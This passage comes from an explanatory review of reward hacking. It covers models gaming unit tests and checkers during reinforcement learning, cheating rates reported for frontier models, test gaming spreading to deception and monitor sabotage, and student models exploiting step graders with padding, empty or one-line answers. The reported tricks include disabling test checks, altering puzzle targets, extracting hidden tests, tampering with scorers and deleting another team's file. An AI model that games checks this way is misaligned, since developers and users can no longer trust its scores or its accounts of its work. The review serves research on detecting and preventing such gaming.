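Neither benchmark measures a student during training, and SpecBench's gap mixes gaming with inability. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a small training task. The student must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file that states the puzzle and another that tests the answer, and it can rewrite both. The proxy score is 1 if the tests pass. The true score, which the researchers did not use in training, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An answer counts as cheating if its proxy score is 1 and its true score is 0.

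The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzles.

They then took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and repeated the training. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way to filter such data, so about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200 examples, were cheats. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at cheating rates between 80% and 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Some of the models that cheated also stopped solving puzzles they had solved before, as one would expect if training favors a reliable trick over honest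 attempts.

The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. The Qwen2.5-7B student almost always disabled the check in the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues also found that cheating learned on the puzzles carried over to HumanEval.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives further reason to doubt that reward alone is enough to teach models to exploit tests. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and added a secure checker to identify wrong solutions that the exploitable ones accepted. It trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt asked them to look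 for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were unintentional mistakes that a weak checker had missed.

The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were therefore about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily.

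These results are compatible with the account of how a trick becomes a habit, but they show that its first steps can fail. A model may almost never sample the trick, and a trick that works on one problem may not work on the next. In Countdown-Code, the same edit works on every puzzle. A single trick is much less likely to work across EleutherAI's 26 kinds of checker, which could explain the slower learning there, although nobody has tested this directly. Qwen3-8B resisted cheating in both projects until Khalifa and colleagues gave it examples. For models of this size, a few cheats in the fine-tuning data may matter more than a weakness in the tests.

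### Rates in frontier models

The most capable models have had far more reinforcement learning than these students. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same agent set-up. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. METR believes the prompts in the set-up can also affect the rate.

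*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects other high figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. A retrieved fix may be correct, in which case the score overstates Claude's ability even though the tests accepted no wrong work.

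Cheating on impossible coding tasks is closer to writing programs that satisfy the tests instead of the task. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of results from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a cheating rate of 37.5% on these tasks, which fell to 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports how often the model was rewarded during training for obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. This happened in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model in a comparison on shared environments. Even at 0.06%, a run of five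 million episodes would include about 3,000 rewarded cheats. The definition excludes special-casing of tests that the model could legitimately see.

The same document reports that Anthropic used older, less capable models to vet some environments from another part of training, where the model operates a computer through its screen. The older models missed exploits that the newer model found. A later audit concluded that about half of the environments rewarded cheating or contained an accessible exploit, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from future runs.

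Several tests suggest that the newest models cheat much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extremely difficult security challenges with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks, and the result is weak evidence about unit tests in particular. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those scenarios include tampering with the scorer and other overreach, such as deleting a file that another team was using.

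A low cheating rate can also mean that the model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026), describes a quick and tentative experiment that added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a separate task with a flawed grader and no planted trap, Fable 5.2 still tailored its program to the evaluation data. If that holds more widely, developers may have reduced flagrant cheating faster than quiet overfitting, which test suites are least able to reveal.

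It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except among GPT models, and that Zhong and colleagues found the same trend, except among Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. SpecBench's gap is weak evidence that stronger models game tests less, because it consists largely of unfinished work, which stronger models produce less of.

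### Spread to other misbehaviour

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to game tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic taught a pretrained model about possible exploits through specially written documents, then trained it in coding environments from the company's real training runs. When the model began to cheat regularly, its misbehaviour scores rose on all the study's evaluations. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the results, and adds that later training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The documents did not raise misbehaviour by themselves, and it stayed flat in a comparison run that penalised cheating, which counts against the objection that the documents made the experiment artificial. A more serious objection is that Claude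 Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both cheated in ImpossibleBench but showed no misbehaviour on the same evaluations, so the spread is not inevitable. It may depend on whether the model treats cheating as forbidden, because the effect was much weaker when the model was told during training that exploits were acceptable. Nobody fully understands why this method, called inoculation prompting, works, and Rogero cites later research that found gaps in the protection.

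## Wrong reasoning that step graders score highly

A step grader can reward wrong reasoning because it misjudges a step, or because the rule for combining step scores favours the wrong solution even when it judges the steps soundly. In the reasoning behind the neighbour-comparing program, a score of 0.9 for the false second step would be a misjudgement. A score of 0.3 is about right, but if the step scores are added together, harmless remarks can still make up for it. A more accurate grader would catch the false step but would not stop harmless remarks from raising the total.

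### Wrong steps that sound right

One process reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which no number can satisfy. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces such mistakes to the labels used to train graders. Annotators and automatic labelling procedures tend to approve steps with certain surface features, such as stock phrases or a typical length, so a grader trained to predict their labels learns to reward these features as well as correctness.

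Suppose 95% of the steps that contain a stock phrase are labeled correct, compared with 40% of the steps that don't. A grader could predict most labels from the phrase alone and would look accurate on ordinary solutions. But a model trained on the grader's scores can learn to write the phrase whether or not the step is right, and then the phrase is no longer evidence of correctness.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two public graders respond to style and to logic. GPT-4o edited solutions to mathematics problems in eight ways. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact, so the score should not have changed. The other four broke the reasoning or its link to the question, so the score should have dropped sharply. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

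| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning intact* | | |
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Reasoning broken* | | |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
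| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both graders correctly ignored changes of style, but neither consistently penalised broken reasoning. It is less clear which grader misses which errors. The averages suggest that Qwen's grader was better at detecting an unrelated question, but according to the paper's discussion, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changed.

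Current PRMs seem to check some of the logic in a solution and miss the rest. Changing only the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, but Qwen's score still fell by 0.85. Tiwari and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, looked for edits that raise a score without improving the solution. They generated chains of reasoning, inserted an error into about half of them, and used 4,687 of the resulting chains. They then padded the chains with restatements, reordered independent steps, or added confident words such as "clearly". None of these edits should change the final answer. The table shows how often each edit raised the score by more than 10%.

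| Grader | Padding | Reordering | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Before the edits, the scores from RLHFlow's grader had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness, against 0.38 to 0.43 for the others. The grader looks the most robust, but its scores held little information about correctness for the edits to disrupt.

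An edit can be useful to a student model even if it doesn't raise the average score. Padding slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's mean score but raised more than a fifth of the individual scores, and reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring versions. Shihab and colleagues did not train a student, so their results show which weaknesses exist but not whether a student would find them.

### Training a student on step scores alone

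Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, using a grader's score as the only reward. One run used the last step's score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, and the other used the lowest step score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter grader.

With the Skywork grader, the student learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

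To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues used problems from the following year's competition. The untrained student's answers scored 0.246 on average and the trained student's 0.641. They then had the trained student's answers rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average fell to 0.472, though it should not have changed if the grader had been responding only to the mathematics. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, and they attribute this 43% to style.

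The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. It presumably reflects content that the grader scores highly whether or not it is correct. The 43% attributed to style is approximate. Rephrasing may leave some stylistic features unchanged, such as the number of steps, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because the comparison did not include rephrased answers from the untrained student, which would have shown how much rephrasing alone lowers the score.

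This result is compatible with the editing test, in which rephrasing hardly mattered. That test used ordinary solutions and the larger Skywork grader, whereas GRPO had trained the student throughout its run to use wording that the smaller grader scored highly. Tiwari and colleagues also ran an automated search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well against the smaller Skywork grader, much less well against the larger one and not at all against Qwen's.

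The student was no larger than either grader, so the experiment shows that a student can game a grader without being more capable than it. The experiment does not show what a stronger student would do. This student could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little to gain from honest attempts. A stronger student could earn more of its score by solving problems, but it might also write errors that are harder to spot.

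*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) describes a similar result in a different kind of model, one that refines a whole text over several passes. The PRM's score rose steadily during training, but task performance did not improve.

With Qwen's grader, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The student answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical error, so the grader did not exactly misjudge it. Each answer's score was the lowest score among its steps, so an answer with only this one step got a perfect score without attempting the problem.

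### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Early attempts to train students on step scores led them to pad their answers. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a student could earn an excessively high total by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues compare the sum of the step scores with their minimum and explain the problem in terms of how much credit each step receives.

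Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and the student must find the original price, which is $50. The solution below starts correctly and then takes 20% of the wrong price. A negative score means the grader classifies the step as wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We want the price before the discount. | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. The shop took 20% off that price. | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
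| 3. So we add back 20% of $40, which is $8. | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4. The original price was $48. | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. Under the minimum, every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, and the steps after it receive nothing. (In practice, training also subtracts a baseline calculated from the student's other answers.)

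The sum makes steps 1 and 2 more likely and steps 3 and 4 less likely, so the student learns to introduce problems without solving them. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. One student, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps about which identities might help and never calculated anything. Using the minimum instead of the sum discourages every step that led to the error.

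The totals for whole answers show the effect of padding. The table also includes the average, another common way to combine scores.

| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| The wrong solution above | 1.1 | 0.28 | −0.5 |
| The wrong solution plus three harmless remarks at 0.9 each | **3.8** | 0.54 | −0.5 |
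| Steps 1 and 2 only | 1.8 | **0.90** | **0.9** |

Three remarks are enough to give the wrong solution a higher summed score than the correct one, and more remarks would raise it without limit. The remarks don't change the minimum, which stays within the range of a single step's score however long the answer is. Cheng and colleagues credit this bounded range with making training more stable.

The average falls between the two. Shihab and colleagues show that adding *m* steps to a solution of *k* steps changes the average as follows:

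change = *m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Here the increase is 3/7 × (0.9 − 0.275), or about 0.27. Padding therefore raises the average whenever the filler scores higher than the rest of the solution, but never above the filler's own score.

To use the minimum without rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues weight the scores so that the lowest dominates, then add them up as usual:

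weighted score of step *i* = score*ᵢ* × exp(−score*ᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ*ⱼ* exp(−score*ⱼ* ÷ *T*)

A smaller *T* brings the sum of the weighted scores closer to the true minimum. At the paper's setting of 0.1, step 3 of the shirt solution receives 95% of the weight, so steps 1 to 3 each get a credit of about −0.49 and step 4 gets −0.01.

### Unfinished and empty answers

Even with the minimum, a student can score higher by stopping early. In the last row of the totals table, steps 1 and 2 alone score 0.9, while the correct solution scores 0.7, because each further step can lower the score.

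Cheng and colleagues trained three student models and compared three sources of reward. The first was a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on PRM800K's human labels, with the reward set by taking the minimum of its step scores. The second was an answer key. The third used the grader on every problem and added the answer key for a random tenth of them, about 800. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

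| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Step grader alone | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Answer key alone | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step grader, plus answer key for a tenth of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

When the sum replaced the minimum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer key, and its accuracy had fallen to around 30% by step 80.

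The mixture probably helps, but by less than the 53.3% result suggests. That result is 4 points above the one for the grader alone, but most of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks the lead averages 0.6 points, though the two other students gained about 2.5 points on those benchmarks.

All these scores come from the best version of each student saved during training, so they don't show what happened later. In every run that relied on the grader alone, the student eventually gamed it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this began around training step 270, when the grader's score rose and accuracy dropped sharply. The students had started replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such graders score each step using only the question and the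 earlier steps, so the score can't take into account that no further steps follow.

The student models found another shortcut when the researchers used a baseline that penalised answers with more steps. The software split answers into steps at blank lines, so the models stopped writing blank lines and put the whole solution into a single step. The grader then had to judge everything at once instead of grading each step.

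The mixed reward kept training stable in the main experiment, but training collapsed at step 365 in a run that gave the step scores double weight. Shortly before the collapse, the student had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended with the correct answer. The answer key checked only the final answer, and the grader had not learned to penalize repetition.

### How labels shape the gaming

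Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that whether a grader learns from human labels affects how student models game it. They trained two graders from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the original model gave to each step being right or wrong when it judged several solutions together.

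The two graders were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. They gave very different results as training rewards, even though Gadetsky and colleagues used the minimum for both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began gaming the human-labelled grader within 50 training steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so after several hundred. With the label-free grader, both models completed all 532 steps without any sign of gaming.

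A third student, Qwen2.5-7B, gamed both graders:

| | Human-labelled grader | Label-free grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming began | around step 30 | around step 100 |
| What the student wrote | nothing, or a few meaningless characters | one correct opening step, then nothing more |
| Typical score | about 0.65 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

For example, the student might rewrite an equation as two cases and then stop without solving either. The step is correct, so the grader scores it highly, but the unfinished solution is useless.

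The graders differed in both their labels and their training method, so Gadetsky and colleagues trained another using the human-labelled grader's method but with labels produced by the label-free grader. With this grader, the student stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote a complete solution as a single long step, which still gets around step grading but is much less harmful. This suggests that the pattern of labels matters more than the training method, although the test covered only one student and did not show why human labels lead to high scores for empty answers.

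The label-free grader may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised graders, so error-finding skill is a poor guide to how well a grader will resist gaming during training. As in the other experiments, the students were no larger than the graders, so we don't know whether a stronger student could game the label-free grader.

Gadetsky and colleagues also tried giving verified rewards on a tenth of the problems, but this did not reliably delay gaming. Every student trained with the human-labelled grader still ended up writing empty or extremely short answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started sooner with the verified rewards than without them. The run in *Stop Summation* was more stable, possibly because the graders differed in size and base model.

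### Step bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers who can check the final answer of every problem can use step scores more safely by rewarding the final answer and adding the step scores only as guidance. This is called reward shaping. If developers aren't careful, the model being trained may pursue high step scores instead of the correct answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts.

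In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of bonus that avoids this. It relies on a potential, Φ, which estimates how promising the work looks at each point. The bonus for a step is the change in potential:

bonus = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and language-model training often sets it to 1. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses are added up, leaving only the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is always zero, every answer to the same question receives the same total bonus.

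In the shirt problem, suppose the potential starts at 0.5 and the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Potential after each step | Bonuses | Total bonus | Total with final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.6, −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct solution scores exactly 1 more than the wrong one, as it would without the bonuses. Padding the wrong solution or stopping it early would not change its total bonus of −0.5. The bonuses still help the student learn, because the large penalty at step 3 shows where the wrong solution failed.

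According to *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), bonuses must take this form to preserve the best policy in general. The guarantee covers only the policy that training eventually reaches. Models trained with and without the bonuses can behave differently during training, and a real run may stop long before either reaches the best policy. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to models that use tools, adds that the guarantee is only approximate under GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

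A good potential is also hard to find, because the ideal one would be based on the true chance of success from each point, which nobody knows. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) therefore treats the method as a model of what good step rewards should look like, without claiming the formal guarantee. It is this cautious even though its step verdicts come from a proof checker, which is far more reliable than a PRM.

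Ordinary PRM scores must be converted into changes in potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose subtracting an answer's average step score from each of its step scores. The wrong shirt solution has an average of 0.275, so its scores become 0.625, 0.625, −0.775 and −0.475. Every answer's adjusted scores add up to zero, so the totals for different answers differ only by the final reward.

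Forbes and colleagues checked the method on VersaPRM, an existing collection of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they added the step labels to the final reward and found the solution with the highest total. About three in ten of these top-scoring solutions had the wrong answer. They also tested Delta, an earlier fix from *On Designing Effective RL Reward* that subtracts the scores of neighbouring steps to keep the total bounded. With Delta, about two in ten of the top-scoring solutions were still wrong, compared with none when they subtracted averages.

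That last result follows from the arithmetic because the adjusted step scores always cancel. The analysis shows that ordinary step scores create an incentive for student models to favor some wrong answers, but Forbes and colleagues did not train a student model to test whether the correction improves learning.

Shaping also doesn't correct a weak final check. If the final reward for the duplicates task comes from the three original tests, the neighbour-comparing program earns all of it, even with shaping.

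### Step graders in large training runs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1*. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. The developers also wrote that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping it up to date would have required separate retraining. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used learned graders only at the last stage, to score human preference, once the model's reasoning was well established.

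*SHAPE* (2026) describes a growing shift from learned PRMs to rule-based step rewards, and attributes the shift to the cost of labels and the risk of reward hacking.

Some later results are more encouraging for learned graders. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter grader that writes out its reasons for each step before giving a final verdict on the whole solution. Another model produced the training labels without seeing the correct answers, by checking each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. The grader's final verdict then served as the reward for training a student model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a student trained on an answer key. A student trained with a version of the grader that gave verdicts without reasons averaged 44.1%, about the same as with the answer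 key.

Giving the whole solution a single final verdict avoids some of the problems of combining step scores, and lets the grader check whether the student has finished. Rahman and colleagues still had to reject badly formatted solutions, including any with text after the final answer. When they added the share of steps marked correct to the reward, students added unnecessary steps and could get full reward by appending an already solved problem.

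The good results with learned graders come from fairly short runs. Cheng and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps and Gadetsky and colleagues for 532, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400. A model that has not gamed its grader after a few hundred steps could still learn to do so later in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

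## What more search and training against an imperfect checker do to correctness

Overoptimization means raising the proxy score past the point where the true score stops rising or starts to fall. This happened in the step-grader experiments, where students' scores kept rising while their accuracy dropped. Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

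Overfitting resembles overoptimization but has a different cause. A model overfits when it learns the training problems themselves instead of a method that works on others, so its score drops on new problems. After overoptimization, the proxy score stays high on new problems because the checker makes the same mistakes there. Adding training problems helps reduce overfitting, but reducing overoptimization requires a better checker or stopping sooner.

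### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Suppose a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. The checker fails correct answers at a rate *r* (the false-reject rate) and passes wrong answers at a rate *a* (the false-accept rate). Then:

share of accepted answers that are correct = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes. The denominator adds the chance that it is wrong and passes. The table assumes a checker that passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

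| Solve rate | Attempts that pass | Passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 83% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 29% |
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 4% |

The same checker is fairly reliable on problems the student often solves and almost useless on those it rarely solves. Rejecting correct answers also lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the checker rejected half of the correct answers, the 83% in the second row would drop to 71%.

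When the solve rate is low, sampling until an answer passes makes a pass more likely, but it doesn't change the chance that the passing answer is correct, which does not depend on the number of attempts. At a solve rate of 2%, one attempt passes 6.9% of the time, and 100 attempts produce at least one pass 99.9% of the time. In both cases, the first answer to pass has a 29% chance of being correct. Fine-tuning a student model on its passing answers to such a problem would therefore train it mostly on wrong answers.

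Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling against an imperfect checker on the HumanEval and MBPP coding tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and EvalPlus's larger test suites to estimate true correctness. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The measured error rates may be too high, because Zhang later found that faulty tests among EvalPlus's additions reject many correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues had already removed the worst cases, including 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the larger suite.

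Across a set of problems, the share even falls with each attempt. Easy problems tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The checker passes all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, which gives the following results:

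| Attempt | Hard problems among those with no pass yet | Passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making even if running it is free. In the experiments themselves, with the harm from a wrong program set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of four models. False accepts rose much more slowly with more attempts for some other models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

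The false-accept rate also depends on the student. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, so developers should remeasure a checker's error rates whenever the model changes. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong, because weaker models produce more wrong answers to begin with. If a student solves 50% of problems and 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 95% of its accepted answers are correct. The share is the same for a student that solves 80% of problems but has 20% of its wrong answers pass.

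### Choosing the answer with the highest score

A pass/fail checker treats all passing answers alike, but a learned grader ranks them. Sampling more answers in best-of-n therefore changes which one is picked, and can favor answers the grader badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the grader's top score. Best-of-4 would pick such an answer 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would pick one 63% of the time.

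Not every grading error makes the true score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a grader whose score equals the true quality plus an unrelated random error. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero:

expected true quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It can fall only if the grader's errors grow as answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the grader's training data, the grader would also reward answers so long that the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues expect that such errors cause most of the decline they observed.

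To measure the decline, they needed a true score that was cheap to compute. They used a grader with 6 billion parameters as the truth and had it label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimized a student against each small grader. The true score first rose and then fell, following a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

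reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original student's. The true score starts at zero, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly losses set in. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 0.6 for 4 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. By these formulas, the true score falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaks for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning.

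The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With larger graders, the true score peaked higher and began to fall later. More training data for the grader also helped, though graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the student for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from that point, though this may depend on the training settings.

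Gao and colleagues also compared students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger student started with a higher true score and gained less. Its true score peaked at nearly the same distance as the smaller student's, although the researchers had expected it to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and true scores was also almost the same for both. This is limited evidence that stronger students don't overoptimize more, since it covers only two sizes of a model family from 2020. The researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the grader.

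Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the student directly on preference comparisons, without a separate grader. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a student should move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons used to train the grader.

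### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Training changes the student, so it can have effects that resampling cannot. Suppose the student with a 2% solve rate is trained against the checker that passes 5% of wrong answers, and each round makes the student reproduce its passing answers in exactly the proportions in which they passed. The outcome depends on which wrong answers pass.

| Share of the student's answers that are correct | Each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing | One kind of wrong answer, 5% of the total, always passes |
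|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% |
| After one round | 29% | 29% |
| After two rounds | 89% | 29% |
| After three rounds | 99% | 29% |

The two checkers start with the same error rate. In the middle column, a wrong answer that passed by luck will probably fail next time. In the right-hand column, every answer that passes the first round also passes later rounds, so the checker can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

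*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so their rate stays constant. Systematic errors depend on the question and the content of the answer, so the model being trained can learn to trigger or avoid them. Voting among several judge models removes only errors that the judges do not share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that when judges make the same errors, adding more of them can make wrong answers more likely to pass.

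For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple threshold:

*J* = (1 − *r*) − *a*

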